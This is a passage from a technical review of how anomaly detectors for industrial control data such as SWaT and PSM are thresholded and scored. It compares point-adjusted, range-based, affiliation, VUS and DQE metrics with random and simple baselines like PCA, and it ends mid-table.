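Garg and colleagues also tested thresholds set by tail probability, using five values from 0.1 down to 0.00001, reasoning that an operator might tune this value early in a detector's use. Streaming versions of the extreme-value method, such as SPOT, update the fit as new scores arrive. Shi and colleagues note that these versions exclude the scores they flag, to keep attacks from changing the threshold. Scores from an attack that stays just below the threshold still enter the fit.

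### Calibrating without test labels on cloud data

Cloud services have the same problem, because operators set a threshold from past data and keep it for a long time while the workload changes. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, tested four deep models and Isolation Forest, a simple tree-based method, under these conditions. They used the first 70% of each recording for training and the rest for testing, and chose every threshold from the training data alone.

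Islam and Miranskyy's alarm rule compares the average reconstruction error over a short recent window with the mean and standard deviation over a longer one, and converts the difference into a likelihood between 0 and 1. An average three standard deviations above the long-run mean gives a likelihood of 0.9987. They searched for the window lengths and threshold that scored best on a validation slice of the training period. The score rewards early detection. It is 0 for a detector that never raises an alarm, 100 for a perfect one, and negative when false alarms dominate.

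Their data form 29 subsets, of which 23 have anomalies in the test period. In four of these 23, all five methods scored exactly 0 and detected nothing. Two were Microsoft service measurements and two came from IBM's cloud console. (Six other subsets also got zeros, but there a silent detector was correct, since the test period had no anomalies.)

Strict calibration also failed by allowing too many false alarms. On one set of simulated computing jobs, false alarms brought the four deep models' scores down to between −3,235 and −8,292, while Isolation Forest scored 47. Islam and Miranskyy traced poor results on some of these jobs to test data that drifted steadily away from the training data, even outside the labelled anomalies.

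They blame many of the near-zero and negative scores on unstable calibration instead of the models. This is plausible for the false alarms. For the four silent subsets, the selection procedure may be a simpler explanation. If a validation slice contains no anomalies, a false alarm can only lower the score, so the search will favour a threshold that never raises one. Calculating AUPRC on those four subsets would help to test this, because a high value would mean that the anomaly scores did separate the anomalies from normal data and the threshold was the problem.

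### From a false-positive rate to a day's work

A false-positive rate becomes meaningful to operators once it is multiplied by the number of decisions in a day. These figures assume a day of normal operation:

| Time between decisions | Decisions a day | False positives at 1% | False positives at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 864 | 86 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 29 | 3 |

Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, used the 30-second interval to justify a false-alarm budget of 0.1% and fixed it before seeing any results. That budget allows about three false alarms a day, which a control room might at least consider. The amount of attack time that detectors catch within it depends heavily on whether the data come from a simulator or a real plant.

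The 864 flagged seconds in the first row could be one alarm of 14 minutes and 24 seconds or hundreds of short ones spread over the day. Scores from neighbouring seconds are similar, and smoothing makes them more so, so false positives usually come in runs. Li and colleagues give an example of two detectors with the same total false-alarm time, one with a few long false alarms and the other with many scattered ones. Both have an F1 of 0.13, although the second would interrupt operators far more often.

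The number of false alarms also depends on how often a detector produces a score. In Blakely's test, one recurrent network produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scored each sample. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the network would raise between one and two false positives a day, compared with 29 for the other detector. A useful report therefore gives the number of separate false alarms per day, their total length, and how close together two alarms must be to count as one.

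Blakely also chooses the threshold from the evaluation data instead of setting it in advance. Blakely takes the last threshold that stays within the budget on each detector's curve of detections against false positives. In the invented test recording, a budget of 10% of the 15 normal moments allows one false positive. The threshold is then 26, and the detector finds three of the five attack moments. With the same budget, the held-out data gave a threshold of 17, which led to four false positives. Blakely's method measures what a detector could catch if operators kept it within the budget, but they still need a way to find such a threshold in advance.

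### Why precision collapses when attacks are rare

Precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.66 would be a typical point-wise result on SWaT. The false-positive rate follows from the 54,621 anomalous and 395,298 normal seconds in the test recording:

true positives = 0.66 × 54,621 = 36,050

false positives = 36,050 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 1,897

false-positive rate = 1,897 / 395,298 = 0.48%

Now suppose a plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year, and the detector keeps the same recall and false-positive rate. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, of which 600 belong to the attack:

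true positives = 0.66 × 600 = 396

false positives = 0.0048 × 31,535,400 = 151,370

precision = 396 / (396 + 151,370) = 0.26%

Precision has fallen from 95% to about 0.25%. To reach even 50% precision, the detector could flag no more than 396 normal seconds a year, about one a day.

A detector with a precision of 0.26% can still be useful. Its false positives add up to 42 hours a year, or about seven minutes a day. If a typical false alarm lasts five minutes, operators would see about 500 a year, or one or two a day. They might accept that if each alarm takes a minute to check, but probably not if each one means stopping the plant. The harder problem may be keeping operators attentive when they see 500 false alarms for one real attack.

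## Counting detections: point-wise, point-adjusted and event-based scores

Once a researcher has fixed the threshold, the alarms no longer change, but the score still depends on whether the researcher counts seconds, whole events or something in between.

### The same alarms under different rules

Suppose a new test recording of the example tank lasts 1,000 seconds and contains two attacks. Event A runs from second 201 to second 300 and event B from second 701 to second 720. The detector raises three alarms of ten seconds each:

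- seconds 291 to 300, at the very end of event A
- seconds 406 to 415, during normal operation
- seconds 721 to 730, just after event B

Point-wise counting gives 10 true positives, 20 false positives and 110 false negatives, and an F1 of 0.13. Point adjustment rewrites the alarms before counting them. If the detector flagged any second of an event, every second of that event counts as flagged. The ten seconds at the end of event A become 100 true positives, event B stays missed, and the 20 false positives stay as they were:

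adjusted F1 = (2 × 100) / (2 × 100 + 20 + 20) = 0.83

Other rules give other results for the same three alarms.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Point adjustment | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Point adjustment, first alarm within 30 seconds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PA%K with K = 20%, partial hits kept | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| PA%K with K = 20%, partial hits removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
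| Composite F-score | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Range-based, coverage only | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Range-based, half the credit for any overlap | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Affiliation | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The detector found one of the two attacks, 90 seconds late, and raised two alarms outside the attacks. Its F1 ranges from 0 to 0.85, depending on the scoring rule.

### The case for point adjustment

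In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) traces point adjustment to a 2018 paper by Xu and others (not the Anomaly Transformer team) and describes it as the default scoring method for most of the deep-learning era.

The reasoning behind the rule is sensible. If a detector flags only the first minute of a ten-minute attack, its point-wise recall for that attack is 10%. But the operator will investigate after the first alarm, and it matters little whether the alarm stays on. Point-wise recall also depends heavily on where the labels start and end, which is often debatable on SWaT. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), a paper on a detector that asks an expert to label a few uncertain cases, justifies the rule on the grounds that one industrial fault often affects many consecutive time steps.

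But this is an argument for counting events, and point adjustment counts seconds, both for detected events and for false alarms. No operator would choose the resulting weights, since flagging one second of SWaT's ten-hour event, even by chance, adds 35,900 true positives, while a one-second false alarm adds only one false positive.

Sørbø and Ruocco recommend the composite F-score where one warning per anomaly is enough. It combines point-wise precision with event recall, the share of events detected. Each detected event counts once, however many of its points are flagged. In the tank example, precision is 10/30 and event recall is 1/2, so the composite F-score is 0.40.

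### Random alarms on SWaT

A detector that ignores the data and flags each second at random with probability *p* will hit an event of *L* seconds at least once with probability:

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

With *p* = 0.01, the chance is 63% for SWaT's shortest event of about 100 seconds, 99.6% for one of average length (550 seconds, leaving out the ten-hour event), and practically 100% for the ten-hour event. Nearly all of the 54,621 anomalous seconds therefore count as detected after adjustment. The false alarms remain few:

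false positives = 0.01 × 395,298 = 3,953

adjusted precision = 54,621 / (54,621 + 3,953) = 0.93

adjusted F1 ≈ 0.96

The choice of *p* matters. The next table assumes that the 34 shorter events all have the average length.

| Share of seconds flagged at random | Adjusted precision | Adjusted recall | Adjusted F1 | Point-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
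| 50% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

On PSM the effect could be stronger because anomalies fill 27.8% of the test period. Random alarms in 1% of the test minutes would have a point-adjusted precision of about 0.97 if at least one alarm fell within each anomalous event.

Lyu credits a 2022 paper by Kim and others (not the team that examined SWaT's attack list) with showing that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment. Kim and others also found that an untrained neural network performed about as well as existing methods even without the adjustment. The second result is more troubling for model designers because a better counting rule alone doesn't fix it.

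Sehili and Zhang (2023) went further and concluded that, under point adjustment, a random guess outperforms every algorithm developed so far. The results of Sarfraz and colleagues mostly support this. On SWaT and two versions of WADI, their random detector has a higher adjusted F1 than all seven published deep and classical methods they list. On the server dataset SMD, however, it scores 0.894, below GDN at 0.929 and the Anomaly Transformer at 0.923.

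Their SWaT results show how much the ranking depends on the counting rule:

| Detector | Adjusted F1 | Point-wise F1 | Range-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |

Random guessing ranks first under point adjustment, GDN under point-wise counting, and TranAD under the range-based score. MERLIN scores within 0.03 of the top under one rule but no better than an always-on alarm under another. An adjusted score can't be converted into a point-wise one, because the adjustment raises F1 by a different amount for each method, such as 0.06 for GDN and 0.72 for MERLIN.

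Sarfraz and colleagues write that the random detector flags each moment with probability 0.5, which by the calculation above would give an adjusted F1 of only 0.36. It would also give a point-wise recall of about 0.5, but they list 0.997. Most likely, the detector gives each moment a random score, and they then used the test labels to pick the best threshold separately for each measure. The best threshold for point-wise F1 flags almost everything, while the best one for adjusted F1 flags very little.

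Even this doesn't fully explain the published 0.963. Sarfraz and colleagues reduced SWaT's test recording to 44,991 rows, about one every ten seconds, so an average event has only 55 rows and is harder to hit by chance. If the 34 shorter events were equally long, the expected adjusted F1 of independent random alarms would peak at about 0.87. The full one-second recording would give the published figure. At 0.87, random alarms would still score level with GDN and TranAD, so the conclusion holds, but this calculation supports it better than the published number does.

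### Demanding more than one hit

The 2022 paper proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which adjusts an event only if the detector flagged more than K% of it. In the tank example, the detector flagged 10% of event A, so with K = 20% the event isn't adjusted.

Definitions of the rule then differ in how they treat the ten flagged seconds. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) keeps them as true positives, which gives the point-wise F1 of 0.13. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) removes them, which gives an F1 of 0. The two papers also differ on whether an event with exactly K% coverage qualifies. Two teams can therefore report different PA%K scores for the same alarms, even with the same K.

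PA%K easily defeats a detector that flags 1% of seconds at random. It copes less well with one that flags slightly more than K%. With K = 20%, suppose a random detector flags a quarter of all seconds on SWaT. It will then cover more than 20% of nearly every event, so nearly every event qualifies:

false positives = 0.25 × 395,298 = 98,825

PA%K F1 = (2 × 54,621) / (2 × 54,621 + 98,825) ≈ 0.53

That is more than twice the score of an always-on alarm. On PSM the same trick could reach about 0.75 if the events are long enough. It works on these datasets because they contain so many anomalous points. If only 0.3% of points were anomalous, flagging a quarter of all points would make precision very low.

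*Detecting the Undetectable* calculates the score for every K from 0 to 100% and reports the area under the curve, which avoids having to choose K. For the tank alarms, F1 is 0.83 when K is below 10% and 0.13 when it is above, so the area is about 0.20. The detector that randomly flags a quarter of SWaT would get about 0.25, close to the always-on alarm's 0.22. The area is therefore much harder to inflate than the score at a single K, although it is harder to explain to an operator.

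Other variants deal with delay. Ordinary point adjustment gives full credit for an alarm in the last second of an attack, when the tank may already have overflowed. Sørbø and Ruocco describe a version that credits an event only if the first alarm comes within a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 30 seconds, event A counts as missed. They consider it much harder, but still possible, for random guessing to score highly under this rule. They also describe a version that adjusts only the part of the event after the first hit, which changes nothing for event A.

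A fixed 30-second limit gives full credit to an alarm at second 30 but none to one at second 31. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead reduces the credit as the delay grows. If the credit halved every 30 seconds, the 90-second delay would leave event A with an eighth of its 100 seconds, and F1 would be 0.16. The rate of decay should depend on the plant, because a 30-second delay may be very long for a substation breaker but negligible for a tank that takes an hour to empty.

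All of these variants still weight each event by its length, so the ten-hour event still makes up two thirds of SWaT's recall.

### Range-based precision and recall

Range-based scoring, which Lyu attributes to a 2018 paper by Tatbul and others, gives each event the same weight. In its simplest form, the recall for one event is:

event recall = α × (1 if any alarm overlaps the event, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of the event covered

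Overall recall is the average over all events. Precision is the share of each alarm that lies within an event, averaged over all separate alarms. The full method can also give more weight to the start of an event and lower the score when several separate alarms cover one event.

The constant α sets the weight given to detecting any part of an event. For the tank, α = 0 gives event A a recall of 0.10 and event B a recall of 0, so the average is 0.05 and F1 is 0.09. With α = 0.5, event A's recall rises to 0.55, the average to 0.275, and F1 to 0.30. A paper that reports a range-based F1 without α omits a setting that can triple the score.

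Range-based scoring largely prevents SWaT's long event from dominating the score. A detector that flags all of that event and nothing else has a point-wise F1 of 0.79 but a range-based F1 of 0.06, because its range-based recall is 1/35.

This probably explains part of the drop between the last two columns of the SWaT table. The Anomaly Transformer falls from 0.765 to 0.331, not far above the 0.22 that a single alarm that never stops would score under the range-based rule. Much of its point-wise F1 may come from the long event, though many short false alarms would also lower its range-based precision.

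Range-based precision weights alarms equally whatever their length, so a false alarm lasting three hours lowers the score as much as one lasting three seconds. That may be about right for an operator who has to check each alarm, but not if the plant shuts down for as long as the alarm lasts.

### Affiliation and near misses

In the tank example, the detector raised an alarm one second after event B ended. Under every rule so far, this counts as a false alarm. Affiliation, which Huet and others proposed in 2022, gives credit for alarms that are close to an event.

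The metric first divides the recording into zones, one per event, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring events. In the tank example, the boundary is at second 500. For each flagged second, the metric then calculates the share of the zone that is at least as far from the event. An alarm right next to event B is closer to it than almost all the rest of zone B, so the precision there is 0.94. In zone A, the alarm within the event scores 1 and the one about 110 seconds later scores 0.36, an average of 0.68. Recall is based on the distance from each second of the event to the nearest alarm. Averaging over the two zones gives a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.85.

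That is the highest score in the first table, even though the detector missed one of the two attacks. The score is correct by its own definition, because all three alarms were fairly close to an attack, but readers need to judge affiliation scores on a different scale. In Lyu's tests on 250 recordings from the UCR Anomaly Archive, the median affiliation F1 of a single random run was 0.68, so a published 0.75 would be barely better than random.

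Lyu also moved otherwise correct detections away from the anomaly to measure how far they could be displaced before the score fell. The affiliation score was still at least 90% of the best real detector's score at the largest displacement tested, four times the typical anomaly length. Point-wise, point-adjusted and range-based F1 stayed at that level only up to half an anomaly length. If the same held on SWaT, an alarm 40 minutes away from a ten-minute attack would hardly lower the affiliation score.

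Li and colleagues found a case in which the affiliation metric gives a higher score to an alarm that misses an event entirely than to one that partly overlaps it.

Affiliation also gives alarms the same credit for being close to an attack whether they come before or after it. An alarm just after the label ends may be a correct response to a tank that is still recovering, as in many SWaT cases, but an alarm ten minutes before the attack cannot be a response to it. A version for plants would need to reward only the later alarm.

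### Volume under the surface

Volume under the surface (VUS) also allows for imprecise labels, but it uses the anomaly scores instead of alarms at one threshold. It adds a buffer on each side of every event, in which the label fades from 1 to 0. It then calculates the area under the ROC curve (VUS-ROC) or the precision-recall curve (VUS-PR) and averages that area over a range of buffer widths. Neither version can be calculated for the tank table, because the example gives only alarms.

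VUS-PR and VUS-ROC are appealing because they don't require anyone to choose a threshold or decide exactly when an attack's effects ended. Li and colleagues show a drawback by taking an alarm that matches an event well and extending it step by step beyond the event. VUS-PR rises from 0.37 to 0.51 before it falls to 0.27, so an alarm that extends moderately beyond the event scores higher than the well-aligned one. VUS-ROC rises from 0.67 to 0.83 and has barely started to fall at the longest alarm they tried.

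### DQE, a measure from 2026

Li and colleagues designed DQE (Detection Quality Evaluation) to separate hits, near misses and false alarms, which other measures mix. Like affiliation, it divides the recording into regions around each event. It then splits each region into the event, a margin on either side, and the rest.

Within the event, DQE gives 1 for any alarm and 0 for none. Alarms in the margin get a score from three quantities: the distance *r* from the event to the closest alarm, the mean distance *m* of the alarms, and their total duration *d*. Each one is divided by the width *w* of the margin:

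near-miss score = (1 − r/w) × (1 − m/w) × (1 − d/w)

With a margin of 50 seconds, the alarm just after event B has a closest distance of about 0 seconds, a mean distance of 5 and a duration of 10, so its score is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. DQE scores distant false alarms separately, based on how much time they take up and how randomly they are scattered. It then combines the results over all thresholds.

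Two of their test cases show what this achieves. In the first, one detector flags all of one event out of five, while another flags each of the five only briefly. The second uses the pair described earlier, which have equal false-alarm time, one in a few long alarms and the other in many short ones.

| Measure | One event fully | All five briefly | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
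| Point-wise F1 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| PA%K | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| VUS-PR | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Affiliation | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DQE | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

In the first case, most operators would probably prefer the detector that notices all five attacks, and in the second, the one that interrupts them less often. Of the measures in this table, only DQE and the range-based F1 score the preferred detector higher in both cases, and the range-based F1 does so only narrowly in the first.

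However, Li and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their own criticisms, so DQE was very likely to pass them. DQE also shares point adjustment's generous rule for hits, which needs only a single alarm anywhere in a ten-hour event. It therefore relies on its false-alarm part to keep random detectors' scores low. The default margin is half the period of the recording, which suits a signal with one clear cycle. A water plant with several tanks filling and emptying at different rates has no single period, so someone has to choose the margin's width.

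### Which replacements hold up?

The evidence for most of these measures comes from the people who proposed them. Lyu, who proposed none of them, tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on twelve measures, including point adjustment. These detectors produced random numbers, random walks, spikes at random or regular positions, or a constant score. Lyu called a measure inflated on a recording if any of these detectors reached 90% of the best score among six real ones.

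A random detector's reported score depends on how many times it is run. If only the best of 41 runs is reported, the detector will look much better than if it is run once.

| Measure | Median score, one random run | Inflated with 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 20% | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
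| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With 41 attempts, the point-adjusted score was inflated on about 76% of the 250 UCR recordings, and the affiliation score on even more. Deep models start from random weights, so researchers often train one several times with different seeds. Lyu advises disclosing the number of seeds behind a score, which is easy to do.

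Lyu explains why measures based on precision and recall remain reliable when tested with random scores. A random score's precision stays close to the share of anomalies, which is 0.34% in the typical UCR recording, and repeated attempts can't raise it much.

SWaT and PSM don't offer this protection. Lyu didn't test SWaT and treats PSM only qualitatively because it is a single recording. The nearest comparison is NAB, where the typical anomalous share is 10%. With 41 attempts there, VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of recordings and the range-based F1 on 35%. Anomalies are even more common in SWaT and PSM. The random detector's PA%K score of 0.53 on SWaT, against a median of 0.05 in Lyu's table, is a sign of the same problem. Anyone who uses these measures on SWaT or PSM should first score a random detector with them and report the result alongside the others.

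The October 2026 survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* compared measures on artificial and real data and strongly advises against point-adjusted F1, which it found unstable as well as inflated. It disagrees in part with Lyu about the replacements. It reports that the range-based F1 and AUPRC often fail to separate good detectors from worse ones, and that the range-based F1 can stay below its maximum even when detection is perfect. When events are long and differ greatly in length, as in SWaT, it favours VUS and two modified forms of affiliation. When events are short and similar in length, it finds little distortion in point-wise F1, PA%K and AUPRC.

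Lyu and the survey reach different conclusions partly because they address different questions. Lyu tests whether a useless detector can score well, while the survey examines whether a measure can distinguish two useful detectors. A measure that gives nearly every detector a low score does well on the first test and badly on the second. It also matters that the survey's first author, Zhijie Zhong, led the work that introduced the modified affiliation scores, as Lyu's account of earlier research shows. VUS-PR does reasonably well in both comparisons.

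According to the survey, PATE, another measure that gives credit for detections close to an anomaly, becomes too slow above 100,000 time steps or 50 events. SWaT's test recording exceeds the first limit, with 449,919 steps.

The choice of measure can also change which detector ranks first. Among the replacement measures in Lyu's tests, it did so on 84% of recordings. This figure is rough because the tests covered only six detectors. The overall order was more stable than first place, but researchers tend to advertise first place.

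For a plant, it may be simplest to report several numbers instead of a single score. An engineer can judge a one-line summary such as "Found 21 of 35 events, half of them within two minutes, with three false alarms a day" without having read a survey's assessment of affiliation scores.

### Point adjustment in 2026, and how to recognise it

Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable*, from July 2026, states that it uses point adjustment, warns that this can overestimate performance, and also reports the point-wise F1 and the area under the PA%K curve. That is a fair way to keep results comparable with older papers. Of the 2026 detectors described earlier, POST also uses adjusted F1, and FirstDiff almost certainly does. These examples don't show what share of new papers use point adjustment, and nobody seems to have counted.

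Sarfraz and colleagues complain that some papers adjust their results without saying so. A reader can look for several signs:

- The method section may mention "segments" that count as detected, or an "adjustment" that follows earlier work, without using the full name.
- In the code, a function takes both the labels and the alarms and returns changed alarms, just before the lines that calculate precision and recall. No honest point-wise score needs such a step.
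- Recall is higher than the number of alarms allows. A detector that flags 1% of SWaT's test recording, for example, can reach a point-wise recall of at most 0.01 / 0.121 = 0.08.
- Different models have exactly the same recall. After adjustment, each event counts entirely or not at all, so all models that miss only one 100-second event on SWaT have a recall of 99.82%. Second-by-second recall would almost never agree so closely.
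- F1 on the full SWaT test recording is above 0.9. The best point-wise value that Sarfraz and colleagues found was 0.833, even with thresholds tuned on the test labels.

The last sign is the quickest to check but the weakest, because a rebuilt test set or a random split can also raise a point-wise F1.

The SWaT scores quoted earlier from Tian and colleagues' October 2026 comparison are far above what point-wise counting usually gives, and very different models score less than a point apart. Point adjustment is the likeliest explanation. Readers can't confirm this from the scores alone, but they can from the evaluation code, which is the first thing to check before repeating any of these numbers.

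## Comparing a deep model with simple baselines

Simple detectors do surprisingly well on SWaT, and some published deep models do worse on PSM than an alarm that never switches off.

### The score of an alarm that never stops

An alarm that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *a*, the anomalous share of the test recording, so its point-wise F1 is:

F1 = (2 × a × 1) / (a + 1) = 2a / (1 + a)

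SWaT's share of 0.121 gives 0.22, and PSM's share of 0.278 gives 0.435. Any useful detector should clear this floor, but not all do. Wang and colleagues list these PSM scores for their forecasting detector CAAD and some of its competitors, without point adjustment:

| Detector | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| KNN (distance to the nearest training readings) | 0.436 | 0.456 |
| *Alarm always on (calculated)* | *0.435* | *0.278* |
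| PCA | 0.424 | 0.413 |
| TranAD | 0.405 | 0.438 |
| CAAD | 0.362 | 0.602 |
| TimesNet | 0.117 | 0.360 |
| VAE (a type of autoencoder) | 0.011 | 0.393 |

CAAD falls below the floor, and the best competitor clears it by 0.001.

The floor of 0.435 applies only if the test data are 27.8% anomalous. Wang and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from the *TAB* benchmark (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which keeps eBay's original test period of 87,841 rows. For CAAD they split only the normal data, 80% for training and 20% for validation, so CAAD's test period is presumably the same. They also label a long window anomalous if any part of it is anomalous. If they scored CAAD on such windows, the anomalous share would be larger and the floor higher, so 0.362 would fall further below it.

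CAAD has by far the best AUPRC in the table, so its scores do separate anomalies from normal data. Its weak point is probably the threshold, which Wang and colleagues set from training data. Qiu and colleagues describe trying ten thresholds, which flag between 0.1% and 25% of the data, and reporting the best result. The F1 column therefore mixes two threshold rules, and choosing the best of ten is much more generous.

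Even that doesn't explain the lowest scores. Flagging a random quarter of the PSM test period would give a precision of 0.278, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.26. The VAE has an F1 of 0.011 although its AUPRC is better than chance, so its F1 probably doesn't come from the best of those ten thresholds.

### Four baselines worth running

The floor only shows that a detector does something. To justify a neural network, a researcher also needs baselines that a competent engineer might use instead. Sarfraz and colleagues propose four, all of which take a single row of readings *x*, with each signal scaled to run from 0 to 1 in the training data:

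- Sensor range: 0 if every signal is within its training minimum and maximum, otherwise 1.
- Vector length: √(x₁² + x₂² + …), with one term per signal.
- Nearest-neighbour distance: the smallest distance from *x* to any training row.
- PCA error: the largest absolute entry of (x − m) − UUᵀ(x − m).

In the last formula, *m* is the average training row. The columns of *U* are the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which normal data vary most. Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps the part of the reading that lies along those directions, and the error is the part left over.

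Suppose the example tank has a level sensor and a pressure sensor at the bottom, and their scaled values always match in normal operation. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and the only component needed is u = (1, 1)/√2. An attacker then forges a level of 0.4 while the pressure is 0.8:

x − m = (−0.1, 0.3)

part along u = (0.1, 0.1)

error = (−0.1, 0.3) − (0.1, 0.1) = (−0.2, 0.2)

The PCA score is 0.2. The other baselines respond differently to this reading and to two others, assuming that the training data cover the full normal range:

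| Level, pressure | Range | Vector length | Nearest neighbour | PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 (normal) | 0 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.8 (forged level) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1.2, 1.2 (overfull tank) | 1 | 1.70 | 0.28 | 0 |

PCA detects the forgery but misses the overfull tank, because the level and pressure readings are still consistent with each other. The range check detects the overfull tank but misses the forgery. Vector length gives the forged reading a lower anomaly score than the normal one. These misses are a good reason to run all four methods.

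None of these baselines uses the order of the readings, so none can distinguish a rising level from a falling one. If a deep model that uses the last 100 rows can't outscore them, either its use of time adds little or the test doesn't measure what it adds.

### What happened on SWaT

Sarfraz and colleagues compared the baselines with seven published detectors, including GDN, TranAD and the Anomaly Transformer. They also built four very small networks from the usual parts of larger ones, such as a single transformer block. They used the recommended settings for each published detector, but one shared set for all the small networks. The table gives point-wise F1 on SWaT, its neighbouring testbed WADI and the server dataset SMD.

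| Detector | SWaT | WADI (127 signals) | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA error | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.572 |
| One graph layer and one recurrent layer | 0.829 | 0.439 | 0.550 |
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.526 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.340 | 0.457 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.463 |
| Vector length | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.404 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Sensor range | 0.231 | 0.101 | 0.132 |
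| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.101 | 0.080 |

PCA error has the highest score on all three. It also leads on SWaT under range-based scoring, with 0.574 against 0.425 for TranAD, the best published detector. Vector length, which uses no model of the plant, beats the Anomaly Transformer on SWaT. Its recall there is 0.648, so it may have detected little besides the ten-hour event that keeps so many SWaT scores near 0.79.

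PCA's lead over GDN on SWaT comes from its higher recall (0.733 against 0.686). On the full recording, that difference would be about 43 minutes of attack time, all of which could come from a few attacks.

The sensor-range baseline does badly because it flags too much. Its precision of 0.131 and recall of 0.979 imply that it flagged about 91% of the test recording. The shift in the conductivity sensor AIT-201 could cause most of these alarms, since one signal outside its training range is enough to trigger one. A range check with some tolerance, or without the signals that drift, would be a fairer baseline for a plant.

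In 2022, Wolsing and other security researchers separately reached a similar conclusion. They found that simple checks, such as limits on a signal's value or rate of change, could perform about as well as complex detectors on several industrial datasets.

### Replacing a network with a linear copy

A deep model could lose to PCA and still have learned something that PCA can't express. Sarfraz and colleagues tested this by making linear copies of trained networks. They ran each network on the training data and recorded its outputs. Then they fitted a single linear layer to reproduce those outputs:

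copy(x) = Wx + b, with W and b chosen to minimise the sum of |copy(x) − network(x)|²

Finally, they replaced the network with the copy and scored the test data again. A linear layer can only add up weighted inputs, so the copy should do much worse if the network's detection depended on more complicated relationships.

| Network | SWaT, original | SWaT, copy | WADI (112 signals), original | WADI, copy |
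|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.571 | 0.543 |
| TranAD | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.511 | 0.572 |
| One graph layer and one recurrent layer | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| One transformer block | 0.787 | 0.772 | 0.534 | 0.521 |

The largest drop is 0.035, and TranAD's copy scores higher than the original on both datasets. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that, on current datasets, these models separate anomalies from normal data in a roughly linear way. They acknowledge that the networks may still be better at forecasting.

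This is strong evidence that nonlinearity adds little to the F1 scores, but weaker evidence that it has little effect on which attacks are detected. On SWaT, missing one more attack of average length would lower GDN's F1 by only about 0.007, so a network and its linear copy could detect different short attacks and still get nearly the same score. Sarfraz and colleagues report high agreement between their predictions, which makes this less likely, but a list of the attacks each model detected would show whether it happens.

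Training GDN may still have been useful. A small linear network trained directly on SWaT scored 0.771, below the 0.808 of GDN's linear copy. Training GDN may have led to a better linear rule than direct training did, although the two linear models also differ in design.

### How far the result goes

Sarfraz and colleagues used the test labels to choose both the threshold and the normalisation for each method. If they had normalised both GDN and PCA with the median and interquartile range, GDN would have scored higher than PCA.

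The models also rank differently by AUPRC. On SWaT, GDN scores 0.762 and PCA 0.744, while the single transformer block scores 0.821 despite a lower F1 than either. The safest conclusion is that the published deep models showed no clear advantage over PCA on SWaT, but this doesn't establish that PCA is the better detector.

One AUPRC in the same results is an artefact. The sensor range gets 0.556 on SWaT, far above chance, even though it flags nearly everything. It gives only two scores, 0 and 1, so its precision-recall curve has almost no points. Joining them with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall, produces exactly this area:

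0.979 × (1 + 0.131) / 2 + 0.021 × (0.131 + 0.122) / 2 = 0.556

Summing precision in steps, as in the earlier AUPRC formula, gives 0.13 instead. Anyone comparing AUPRC values should check which method the code uses, especially for baselines with only a few distinct scores.

Sarfraz and colleagues advise using validation data to choose the number of components for the PCA baseline, because this number can affect the result. They kept 30 components for SWaT and WADI, and didn't test PSM.

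### Do deep models do better on curated data?

If SWaT is a poor test, its results may be unfair to deep models. TSB-AD is a large benchmark meant to avoid the faults of older datasets. Its multivariate part has 180 test series and 20 more for tuning. Its creators' software page, *TSB AD*, describes a comparison of 40 detectors with VUS-PR as the main measure. The page reports that the findings challenge the belief that advanced neural networks are superior.

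Newer models have since done better on it. Park and Kang (2026), in *PaAno*, compared their own detector with 31 others on the multivariate series:

| Detector | VUS-PR | Point-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|
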